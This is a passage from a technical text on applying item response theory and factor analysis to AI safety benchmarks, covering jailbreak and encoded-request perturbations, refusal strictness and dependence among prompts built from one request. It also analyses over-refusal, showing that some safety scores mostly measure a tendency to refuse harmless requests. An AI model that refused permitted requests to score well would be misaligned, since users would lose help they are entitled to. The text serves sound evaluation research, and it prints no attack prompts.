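### Strict and essential unidimensionality

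A test is strictly unidimensional if a single latent trait accounts for every relationship between its items. The psychometric paper *unidim* points out that no test with more than three items can meet this standard. Items always have other things in common, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, so psychometricians ask how close a test comes to meeting it.

In *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach* (1990), William Stout proposed a weaker standard than local independence, called "essential independence". Items may still be related once the trait is fixed, but their remaining covariance, averaged over all pairs, must shrink toward zero as the test gets longer. If one trait is enough to achieve this, the test is essentially unidimensional.

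Suppose that evaluators apply ten perturbations to each of 100 requests, which gives 1,000 scenarios. Any one scenario shares its request with 0.9% of the others and its perturbation with 9.9%. With 1,000 requests, the share with the same request falls to 0.09%, but the share with the same perturbation stays at about 10%. Adding requests therefore makes a weakness tied to one request fade from the average, but not a weakness tied to one perturbation. If skill at decoding affects the encoded scenarios, it remains a second trait by Stout's weaker standard however many requests the evaluators add.

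### What the checks can show

Most checks start from the correlations between items across all test-takers. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved factors that would reproduce those correlations. An item's loading measures how strongly it is linked to a factor, and a factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the items' variance it accounts for. A common rule accepts a test as unidimensional if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second, or four times in a stricter version. In *Injection Drug Use Quality of Life scale (IDUQOL)*, a 21-item questionnaire passed the stricter version with a ratio of 4.3, although the first factor explained only 30.5% of the variance.

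The ratio is a lenient test. Suppose that half the items in a long test measure one trait and half measure another, that all the items are equally good, and that the two traits have a correlation of φ (phi). The first factor will be what the halves have in common and the second will be the contrast between them, and the ratio of their eigenvalues will be roughly

(1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ).

A ratio of 3 could therefore come from two traits with a correlation of only 0.5 or from one trait with some minor disturbances.

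Two fit indices test more directly whether a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the number of parameters, and analysts usually want it below 0.06. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which no variables are correlated, and the usual target is at least 0.95. These indices can contradict the eigenvalue rule. In *The Sussex Oxford Compassion for the Self Scale validity*, the researchers treated a questionnaire as unidimensional because it passed the rule of three, although the one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.089 and a CFI of 0.853.

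Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with those from random data of the same size and keeps the factors whose eigenvalues are larger. It shows whether a factor is more than noise, but a factor that passes can still be too small to matter.

A bifactor model is better suited to judging how much a general factor contributes. Every item loads on the general factor, and subsets of items can also load on specific factors. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* describes versions with separate specific factors for positively and negatively phrased questions. Analysts can then calculate how much of the variance in the total score comes from the general factor. In *The Schizotypal Ambivalence Scale*, all the common factors together accounted for 93% of that variance and the general factor for 71%. An adversarial benchmark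 could have a general factor for robustness and a specific factor for each perturbation, which would show how much the overall attack success rate depends on the choice of perturbations. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted such a model.

Two other statistics often appear as evidence of a single trait and are not tests of it. One is the Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin (KMO) index, which compares the correlations between items with the partial correlations that remain after accounting for all the other items. A value near 1 means that the items overlap enough to make factor analysis worthwhile. *Validation of the Chinese version of the exercise empowerment scale* uses the index in this way, as a condition for starting the analysis. Suppose that ten items measure one trait and ten measure a completely unrelated one, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two items for the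 same trait. The partial correlations within each set are 0.1, so the index is

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.96.

Zhang and colleagues cite a KMO of 0.942 for MultiJail as part of their evidence that safety is a single trait, but data that reflect two unrelated traits can have a higher KMO.

The other statistic is the correlation between θ and the raw share of safe responses. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six safety benchmarks and found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 every time. They concluded, partly for this reason, that the assumptions of IRT appear reasonable for such benchmarks. However, θ is estimated from a count of safe responses weighted by each item's discrimination, so it will usually track the plain count whatever the items measure. In the Rasch model, θ and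 the plain count give the same ranking on a shared set of items, so the rank correlation is exactly 1 even if the responses are coin tosses.

Spagliardi and colleagues also compared the predicted and observed shares of safe responses to each scenario, and the typical error was at most 0.04. This check is weak too, because each scenario has its own difficulty parameter, which can adjust to match the observed share. They acknowledge that they used the same data to fit the model and to make the comparison.

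### Four studies with different answers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, added a fourth analysis, *BenchMIRT*, in September 2026. It fits several traits at once to the responses on safety and reasoning benchmarks.

| Study | Language models | Benchmarks | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | MultiJail, with XSafety as a check | One, with an eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 on MultiJail and 3.31 on XSafety |
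| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 to 82 per benchmark | Six safety benchmarks, each on its own | One per benchmark, by assumption |
| Ai2 | 100 | Ten for safety and six for reasoning | Two: safety and general reasoning |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight safety benchmarks together | Three: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm |

Zhang and colleagues required a ratio above 3 to fit a single θ. They regard unidimensionality as well supported on MultiJail, where the ratio was 7.37, and borderline on XSafety, where it was 3.31. By the formula for two equal halves, the MultiJail ratio could come from two traits correlated at 0.76, and the XSafety ratio from two traits correlated at 0.54.

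Another result from Zhang and colleagues counts against a strict single trait. If one trait explained everything, the kinds of harm that were hardest to handle safely would be largely the same for every language model. They ranked 18 kinds of harm for each configuration and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which was 0.465. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between two configurations, even though many of them are the same language model at different sampling settings. Each configuration gave well over a thousand responses per kind of harm on average, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The underlying differences may still be small, because the average share of safe responses was between 86% and 98% for every kind of harm. One dominant trait with many minor exceptions would fit both results.

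Spagliardi and colleagues did not test for further traits and list this as a limitation. They suggest that a language model might resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. One of their results suggests that a single trait may be too few even within one benchmark. They used an adaptive procedure to choose more than 3,000 items from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven categories of safety. The resulting ranking of models correlated with the full-benchmark ranking at only 0.82, compared with 0.97 for random selections of the same size. The procedure tends to select items with high discrimination, and if those items measure something narrower than the whole benchmark, its ranking will diverge from the overall score. Poor estimates of discrimination could have the same effect, and each trial had only 19 language models for calibration.

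Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption of a single trait by fitting a two-parameter model to each of eight benchmarks, which gave every language model eight values of θ. They then ran a factor analysis on those values for the 134 language models that had a valid score for every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance and had an RMSEA of 0.32, more than five times the usual limit. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

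The evidence against one factor is much stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Eight scores have only 28 correlations between them, and a three-factor model has 21 free parameters to fit them, so a good fit is not very surprising. RMSEA did not reach the usual target with any number of factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. They therefore treat "at least two" as their robust conclusion and use the third factor to describe additional structure.

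They also checked whether the result depended on their two-step method. They fitted models with one to four traits directly to 5,055 items and measured how well each predicted the responses of held-out language models. A second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by another 6,794 and a fourth by another 2,286. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two traits.

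### Refusing more or judging better

One way to reconcile these findings is that harmful requests alone produce a single factor, and that harmless requests reveal this factor to be partly a general tendency to refuse. MultiJail is a set of harmful requests, so a language model can do well on it by recognising harm or by refusing almost anything suspicious. A simple model separates the two. Let d be how well a language model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and let s be its strictness:

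P(refuses a harmful request) = σ(d + s)

P(answers a harmless request) = σ(d − s).

A language model with d = 2 and s = 0 refuses 88% of harmful requests and answers 88% of harmless ones. Another with d = 0.5 and s = 1.5 also refuses 88% of harmful requests but answers only 27% of harmless ones. A benchmark of harmful requests measures the sum d + s, so it gives both models the same θ. It also shows a single factor whether d or s varies more.

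Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,318 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Its θ, which is higher for models that answer more of them, had correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with θ on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. If d and s vary independently across language models, the expected correlation is

(variance of d − variance of s) ÷ (variance of d + variance of s).

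The observed correlations then imply that strictness accounts for 83% to 89% of the differences between language models on the harmful requests. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks also differ in topic and wording, but it suggests that their θ mostly measures strictness.

As independent support for a single trait, Zhang and colleagues cite research that traces refusal to a single direction in a language model's internal activity. That finding is equally consistent with the trait being strictness, since the same mechanism could produce refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

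The reconciliation explains what a single factor may consist of, but not why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed more than one. OR-Bench-Hard loads on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with the opposite sign. Even when they allowed only one trait in the item-level analysis, the average loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. The extra factors come from other benchmarks. Two of these, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, consist of harmful requests, so they should have loaded on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench if harmful requests always produced one factor.

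A better explanation for the disagreement may be that Zhang and colleagues looked within benchmarks while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked across them. All the MultiJail scenarios came from one set of requests and were scored by the same judge, which removes many possible sources of a second factor. A few unusual language models can also inflate the first factor, so part of the ratio of 7.37 may reflect the contrast between the Grok configurations without reasoning and the other models and configurations.

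Strictness also complicates averaging several benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. When they scored OR-Bench-Hard in the usual way, with a higher score for answering harmless requests, the three benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.18. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation rose to 0.78, and 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the combined ranking with a correlation of 0.96, the best result of the seven combinations they tried. But the reversed combination rewards a language model for refusing harmless requests, so it is a bad score to maximise even though it was the easiest to measure precisely.

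Ai2 found a different pattern in WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts. Performance on the harmless prompts was more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. Ai2's language models were all open-weight and dated from March 2025 or earlier, and some may have failed because they misunderstood the prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so their analysis could not have separated such misunderstanding from strictness.

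### Factors that may come from the judges

Factor analysis finds groups of items on which language models differ in similar ways, but it does not identify the cause. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests. One task, meant to test deduction, states which animals fear which others and asks what a named animal is afraid of. Its items formed three clusters according to the correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The language models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name, perhaps because wolves are a common-sense thing to fear.

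Something similar may have happened with the eight safety benchmarks. The table compares each benchmark's factor with its scoring method.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Harmful requests in altered styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
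| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | BLEURT-20, a learned measure of text similarity | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | String matching | Contextual harm |

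The factors group the benchmarks by scoring method: language-model judges, other learned scorers and string matching. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, so the idea that scoring produced the factors is an inference from their list of judges. A random split of the benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would match the scoring methods one time in 210. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the categories are somewhat flexible. SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned judge, for instance, could arguably belong with the other learned scorers.

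String matching is the most plausible mechanism. It looks for stock refusal phrases, so it can miss a refusal in unusual words and can count an apology followed by full compliance as a refusal. Two benchmarks that use it will both be sensitive to how a language model phrases its responses. The benchmarks' content also fits the factor names poorly. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, like HarmBench, and has no obvious connection to contextual harm. Grouping Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA is also odd.

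Some evidence also counts against this reading. The strictness and contextual-harm factors correlate at 0.65, so the string-matching benchmarks must capture much of the same behaviour as the others. The two learned scorers also behave very differently. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same language model again, the labels changed on a median of 2.8% of items for Do-Not-Answer and 25% for TruthfulQA. A shared scoring error is therefore a less convincing explanation for that pair.

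Each of the two smaller factors rests on only two benchmarks. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are linked by a single correlation of 0.58, which could come from their content, their scoring or anything else they have in common. Questionnaire research faces the same problem. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that apparent factors may reflect method effects, such as parallel wording, instead of distinct psychological traits.

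In their appendices, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues vary the number of factors and the extraction method, and repeat the analysis on individual items. Every version uses the same labels from the same judges, so these checks cannot establish whether AdvBench separates from HarmBench because of how responses were scored. Relabeling all the responses with one judge and repeating the factor analysis would test this directly. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench, scoring would be the likely cause of the original separation. The researchers have released their responses and scores, so the test would not require new responses from the language models.

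Of the eight benchmarks, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark is the most relevant to perturbations, because it presents harmful requests in altered styles. It loads on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which suggests that a change of style can make a request harder without greatly changing which trait the scenario measures. Ai2's results also suggest this. Three sets of jailbreak prompts, WildJailbreak, JailbreakTrigger and Do-Anything-Now, correlated with its safety trait at 0.88 to 0.91, and HarmBench at 0.90. (Ai2's table prints these with a minus sign, since the direction of a latent axis is arbitrary.) Both results are for whole benchmarks, so a single style or template could still behave differently.

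However, if the common factor is mostly strictness, a language model might pass the stylistic test because it refuses strange-looking text, not because it recognizes the harmful request. Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by testing the model on harmless requests in the same styles.

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark also has a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA. This is puzzling because the strictness and truthfulness factors are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a benchmark that measured strictness alone should have almost no correlation with TruthfulQA. One possibility is that more capable language models tend to answer more truthfully and are also better at working out what a disguised request means. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test this, which would require a separate measure of capability.

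### Ordinary ability as a second trait

The Stanford AIMS Lab's two-trait equation provides such a measure, by giving each language model one value for robustness, θ_R, and another for ordinary ability, θ_C. In the notation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use for their item-level analysis, it becomes

P(safe) = σ(a_R θ_R + a_C θ_C + c).

Each scenario has two discriminations, a_R and a_C, one for each trait, and a constant c that is higher for easier scenarios. For encoded requests, a_C could be negative, because a model must decode the request to comply with it.

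Suppose language model X has high robustness and high ability, with θ_R = 2 and θ_C = 2. Model Y is weaker in both, with θ_R = 0 and θ_C = −1. Results on the plain scenarios depend only on robustness (a_R = 1, a_C = 0, c = 0), while results on the encoded ones depend on both traits (a_R = 0.5, a_C = −1, c = 1).

| | Plain scenarios | Encoded scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% safe | 50% safe | 69% |
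| Model Y | 50% safe | 88% safe | 69% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, X and Y have the same attack success rate, 31%. This rate doesn't show that X has a gap in its safeguards for encoded text, or that Y mostly fails to understand such text. The two models need different remedies, and Y's good result on encoded requests may not last. If its developer raises its ability to θ_C = 2 and leaves its robustness unchanged, Y will respond safely to only 27% of encoded requests. Its overall attack success rate would then rise, as if its robustness had declined.

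The benchmark's composition also determines which language model looks safer. With four plain scenarios for every encoded one, X is safe 80% of the time and Y 58%. With the proportions reversed, the figures are 58% for X and 80% for Y.

Ai2's results show that a benchmark's safety score can mostly reflect general ability. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions for which the stereotyped answer differs from the one the evidence supports. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety, so a low score may mainly show that a language model has trouble following the question. Scores on WMDP, which counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. Spagliardi and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP as one of their six benchmarks and called its θ "latent safety ability". The biology part passed their checks as well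 as the other benchmarks did, although it may largely measure ignorance of biology.

A single benchmark can measure both safety and general reasoning. Ai2 found that most of HarmBench correlated with the safety trait, while its copyright questions correlated more with general reasoning. These questions include requests for song lyrics, which a language model can reproduce only if it can recall them.

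Ai2 also reports that its model correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each language model would do equally well on every question in a benchmark. The simpler method did not account for differences in difficulty, so an ordinary item response model with one trait would probably have beaten it too. The improvement therefore does not show that two traits are better than one.

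The two-trait model needs more varied data than a single-trait one. An analyst can rotate the two axes, adjust every discrimination to match, and get the same predictions, so responses to harmful requests alone are not enough to identify which axis is robustness. Ai2's six reasoning benchmarks help by tying one axis to general reasoning. Ai2 cautions on its page that a different selection of benchmarks could produce different traits.

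General reasoning may also be the wrong ability to measure for some perturbations. To find out whether an encoding tests decoding skill, evaluators can give the same language models harmless tasks in that encoding, such as decoding a sentence and translating it. Success on these tasks would tie the second axis to decoding skill, and a_C would then measure how much the encoded harmful requests depend on that skill.

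## Dependence among prompts built from the same request

A second trait, such as decoding skill, can account for an ability that affects many scenarios. Adversarial benchmarks also contain much smaller clusters of scenarios, because evaluators often build a dozen from one request. If a language model's responses within a cluster agree more than θ predicts, an analysis that ignores the clusters counts the same evidence several times.

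### Local independence

Local independence, the assumption that only θ connects a language model's responses to different scenarios, has a simple formula. If x₁ to xₙ are the responses to n scenarios, then

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ),

where the vertical bar means "given". In 1968 Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry illustrated the idea with 1,000 people and two journals, A and B.

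| | Readers of A who read B | Non-readers of A who read B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 260 of 500 (52%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| High education | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Low education | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

In the whole sample, readers of A are nearly twice as likely as other people to read B. The difference disappears among people with the same level of education, so education fully explains the connection. θ plays the same role in an item response model. But if the publisher sold A and B as a joint subscription, readers of A would be more likely to read B even among equally educated people.

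A model's results on scenarios built from the same request can be dependent even after accounting for its θ. If a developer has trained a language model intensively to refuse requests about explosives, the model will probably resist all twelve versions of such a request better than its θ implies. If the developer has patched a well-known role-play template, the model will also resist that template whatever the request. A benchmark that crosses requests with templates has both kinds of dependence by construction.

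Prompts built from the same request violate local independence when a particular language model is unusually weak or strong on that request. A request that is hard for every model does not cause a violation, because b already includes that difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' equation has a term, δ, for a model's special weakness in a language, but none for its weakness on a request.

### What the dependence costs

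Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same village. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for such surveys:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

For an adversarial benchmark, m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between responses to two versions of the same request. Dividing the number of scenarios by the design effect gives the number of independent scenarios that would be equally informative. With 20 requests in 12 versions each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 240 scenarios provide about as much information as 56 independent ones.

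| Requests | Versions of each | Scenarios | Equivalent independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 | 56 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 240 |

At this correlation, 20 requests can provide no more information than 67 independent scenarios, however many versions of each the evaluators write. If scenarios that share a perturbation are also correlated, at 0.1, the design effect for the 240 scenarios rises to 6.2, and they provide only as much information as 39 independent ones.

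Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect. If 20% of the responses to the 240 scenarios are unsafe, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A design effect of 4.3 widens it to about 10.5 points, enough to make many published differences between language models uncertain.

The right value of ρ depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For an attack success rate that should hold for new requests, ρ includes the differences in difficulty between requests, because another 20 requests might have been harder. When the evaluator estimates θ, b already accounts for those differences, so only the remaining correlation matters.

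Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. One of his examples of a cluster is a question translated into several languages. The software library *evalci* (2026) gets a similar result by resampling whole clusters instead of single responses. However, *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors are too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and a benchmark with 20 requests has only 20 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with clustered questions and recommends a Bayesian model that explicitly includes the clusters.

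Evaluators can also cluster standard errors by two factors at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, combined 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 invented biographies, much as a safety benchmark combines requests with templates. Clustering by both question and biography changed the standard errors but not the estimated effects. The large effects of ideology remained significant, while several small effects of race and age did not.

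### False factors and distorted discrimination

Dependence can also make a test appear to measure a common trait when it doesn't. Suppose the 20 requests have nothing in common, so that two scenarios correlate at 0.3 if they share a request and at zero otherwise. Cronbach's alpha, the most common index of a test's reliability, would still be 0.77 for the 240 scenarios, a value many researchers would accept.

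A factor analysis of these data would give 20 equal factors, one per request, each with an eigenvalue of 4.3. But if the evaluators had written 60 versions of one request and 12 of each of the others, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 0.3 × 59 = 18.7, more than four times the next largest. The test would then pass even the stricter eigenvalue rule for unidimensionality, although its apparent general factor would be resistance to a single request.

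The overrepresented request would also distort estimates of discrimination. Because θ would mostly reflect that request, its 60 versions would get high values of a and all the other scenarios would get values near zero. *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* cites psychometrician Wendy Yen's warning that ignoring dependence biases discrimination and makes estimates of ability look too precise. If no request dominates, discrimination can instead be underestimated, because the models' particular strengths and weaknesses act as extra noise and flatten the curves.

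Adaptive testing can make the problem worse, because a program that selects scenarios with high discrimination would tend to pick several versions of the overrepresented request. Those versions would take up much of a short test, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten scenarios for several of their benchmarks.

### Finding dependence with Q3

The most widely used check for this dependence is Q3, which Yen proposed in 1984. The analyst fits the item response model and subtracts the predicted probability of a safe response from each actual response, which counts as 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. If the predicted probability is 0.7, a safe response leaves a residual of 0.3 and an unsafe one leaves −0.7. Q3 is the correlation, across language models, between the residuals for two scenarios. If models that do better than predicted on one version of a request also tend to do better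 than predicted on another, Q3 for that pair will be high.

Psychometricians have never agreed on how high Q3 must be before two items count as dependent. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found published studies that used cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and even 0.7, often without giving a reason. The choice can determine whether a pair of items is flagged. For example, on a questionnaire about hyperactivity in 566 Danish schoolchildren, the items "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn" had a Q3 of 0.34, which is above a cutoff of 0.3 but below one of 0.5.

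To test whether a Q3 of 0.34 could be chance, Christensen and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets for this questionnaire that fitted the Rasch model and had no dependence. The largest Q3 exceeded 0.19 in only 5% of them, so 0.34 was very unlikely to be chance. They recommend running such a simulation for each new data set. As a rough guide, they suggest looking for values more than 0.2 above the average Q3, because the average is normally negative. In the Rasch model each respondent's residuals add up to about zero, so with n items the average is about −1/(n − 1). For the nine hyperactivity items that gives −0.125, and the observed average was −0.12.

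Q3 is much less reliable with few respondents. In simulations by Christensen and colleagues, the critical values were highest at the smallest sample size, 200. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 language models for their factor analysis, and Zhang and colleagues had 61 configurations of only 16 models. With 134 independent models, roughly 1% of unrelated pairs of scenarios would exceed 0.2 by chance, which means about 300 false positives among the 28,680 pairs in a benchmark of 240 scenarios. With 16 models, there would be more than 6,000. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which checks the criteria that graders use to score language models, found Q3 biased with 48 observations and set its threshold by simulation.

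With few language models, it makes more sense to compare average Q3 values than to look for individual pairs of scenarios with unusually high Q3. In the 240-scenario benchmark, 1,320 pairs share a request. If their average Q3 is clearly above that of pairs that share neither a request nor a perturbation, scenarios built from the same request are dependent, even if no single pair's Q3 is unusually high.

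### Tests of dependence in language-model benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared averages in this way, but grouped the pairs by kind of harm. The average Q3 was 0.027 for pairs in the same category and 0.004 for pairs in different ones, and they concluded that the dependence was well below the usual cutoff of 0.2. That cutoff is for single pairs, and an average can be low even when a minority of pairs are strongly dependent. A category with 17 requests in ten languages has 170 scenarios, each of which shares its request with only 9 of the other 169. If Q3 were 0.3 for those pairs and zero for the rest, the category average would be 0.016. The result therefore does not show whether translations of one request are strongly dependent, but this could be checked directly with the released data.

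Two studies of ordinary capability benchmarks had far more language models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, analysed five benchmarks with more than 3,000 models. A single-trait item response model fitted each benchmark with an RMSEA between 0.044 and 0.069, which they rated as good or acceptable. RMSEA measures overall fit, so it could miss a minority of strongly dependent pairs of items. That minority may be larger in adversarial tests. If a benchmark combines each of 20 requests with each of 12 perturbations, about 13% of prompt pairs share a request or a perturbation.

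Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from six other benchmarks and more than 4,000 models. They compared six structures, including a single general factor, a separate factor for each benchmark and a combination of both. Under every structure, some pairs of items were more closely related than the factors could explain. Some structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, so the benchmark labels did not fully capture the dependence.

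The two results are compatible, since a model can fit well overall while a minority of pairs remain strongly related. The random assignments also suggest that grouping adversarial scenarios by request and perturbation may miss other things they share, such as a topic or a characteristic phrase.

### Testlets and other remedies

Educational testers often ask several questions about one reading passage. Wainer and Kiely named such a group of items a testlet in 1987, and the versions of one request form a testlet in much the same sense. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, proposed a model that gives each test-taker an extra term for every testlet. A version for adversarial tests needs two such terms:

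P(safe) = σ(θ_j − b_i + u_jr + v_jp).

The term u_jr is how much stronger language model j is on request r than its θ implies, and v_jp is the corresponding difference for perturbation p. The analyst assumes that each set follows a normal distribution around zero and estimates its spread. If u has a standard deviation of about 1.2 logits and v is zero, a model's underlying tendencies on two versions of a request correlate at 0.3, and the safe or unsafe labels correlate somewhat less. A u of −1.2 would lower a model's chance of a safe response from 73% to 45% on every version of the request.

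These terms are called random effects, and they need more data and computing than the Rasch model. With 61 configurations and 315 requests, the model would have more than 19,000 values of u. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.testlet* (2026) recommends a Bayesian fit that shrinks these values toward zero. That program puts each scenario in only one testlet, so it can model dependence by request or by perturbation, but not both. Using a single spread for all requests is also an approximation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that some clusters contain more redundant questions than others, and suggests checking the random-effects estimate against clustered standard errors.

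*Joint Testlet Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Paired Local Item Dependence* describes the testlet model as a bifactor model with one factor for general ability and another for each testlet. An unrestricted bifactor model is more flexible because each scenario has its own loading on the factor for its request, so a close paraphrase can depend on that factor more than an encoded version does. This requires estimating 240 extra loadings for the example benchmark, which is unrealistic with a few dozen language models. The usual bifactor model also allows each scenario only one specific factor, so it cannot include both the request and the perturbation without an extension.

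The simplest remedy is to give each language model only one version of each request, chosen at random. This removes the dependence between versions, but each model then faces 20 scenarios instead of 240. Since the 240 gave only as much information as about 56 independent ones, the standard error rises by two-thirds. *The Masked Advantage*, the study of cultural knowledge in several languages, keeps all its data but estimates a separate θ for each language, so each θ also depends on only one version of every question.

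Using one item per testlet can also change what a test measures. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007), in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?*, give the example of the US military's aptitude test. Its reading section had passages of about 300 words with five questions each, and questions on the same passage were unlikely to be locally independent. When the test was made adaptive, the developers replaced these with passages of about 120 words and one question each. The new section correlated only 0.38 with the old one, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections, and was more closely related to vocabulary. An evaluator who kept only the shortest or plainest version of each request could similarly measure a narrower kind of robustness.

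The last option is to score the request as a unit, for example by counting how many of its 12 versions drew a safe response. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proved in 1988 that a single trait can still explain the relationships between testlets when items within them are dependent. Christensen and colleagues tried this on the hyperactivity questionnaire and found that combining dependent items gave a better fit and more information than deleting them. This approach has a serious drawback for adversarial tests, because the count does not record which perturbations succeeded. It also does not remove the dependence between requests that share templates.

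Random effects for both request and perturbation seem the best default for evaluators who want to compare perturbations. They use every response and account for both sources of dependence, though the estimates of spread will be rough when few language models are tested.

### Repeated sampling

Evaluators create another kind of cluster when they send the same scenario to the same language model several times. Zhang and colleagues decided to collect ten responses per scenario after running a simulation in which a single trait explained everything. They measured how much of the variance was explained by the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the items that varies most. It explained only 24% with one response per scenario, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

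The increase is almost what simple averaging would produce. If 24% of the variance is signal and 76% is noise, averaging ten responses divides the noise by ten, and the signal becomes 24 ÷ (24 + 7.6) = 76% of the remaining variance. The first component's share therefore depends on the number of responses as well as on the trait. Zhang and colleagues compare MultiJail, which has ten responses per scenario, with XSafety, which has one, so some of the gap between the eigenvalue ratios (7.37 for MultiJail and 3.31 for XSafety) may reflect the noisier data on XSafety.

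Averaging ten responses also changes what an item measures, from whether the language model was safe on one occasion to how often it is safe. A model that fails one time in ten will look similar to one that never fails, although an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Averages also hide how consistent a model is. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the more robust models tended to give a mixture of safe and unsafe responses to the same scenario, while Grok's failures were more consistent.

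Extra responses cannot replace extra language models or requests. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated queries reduce noise but add no independent respondents, and the precision of item estimates depends mainly on the number of respondents. The repeated responses may also be dependent given θ. If the item response model predicts an 80% chance of a safe response and the true chance is 60%, the prediction is too high for all ten responses.

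Takayama and Shimizu allow for dependence among responses to the same item by treating them as one cluster when calculating standard errors for ability, but they still assume that different items are independent. For a benchmark of perturbed requests, each cluster would have to include the responses to every version of a request.

Zhang and colleagues appear to have counted each response as a separate observation when they compared the Rasch model with the 2PL. Their Bayesian information criterion (BIC) values imply about 1.9 million observations, the total number of responses. The 2PL's BIC is better by more than 25,000 points. The Rasch model would have the better BIC if ten responses to a scenario carried no more information than about 1.3 independent ones. That much redundancy seems unlikely, so the 2PL is probably still the better choice, but the evidence for it is weaker than the margin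 suggests.

### Adaptive and multi-turn attacks

Fixed scenarios at least give every language model the same test, but many real attackers read each response before choosing the next prompt. Different models therefore receive different prompts, and more robust models tend to receive harder ones.

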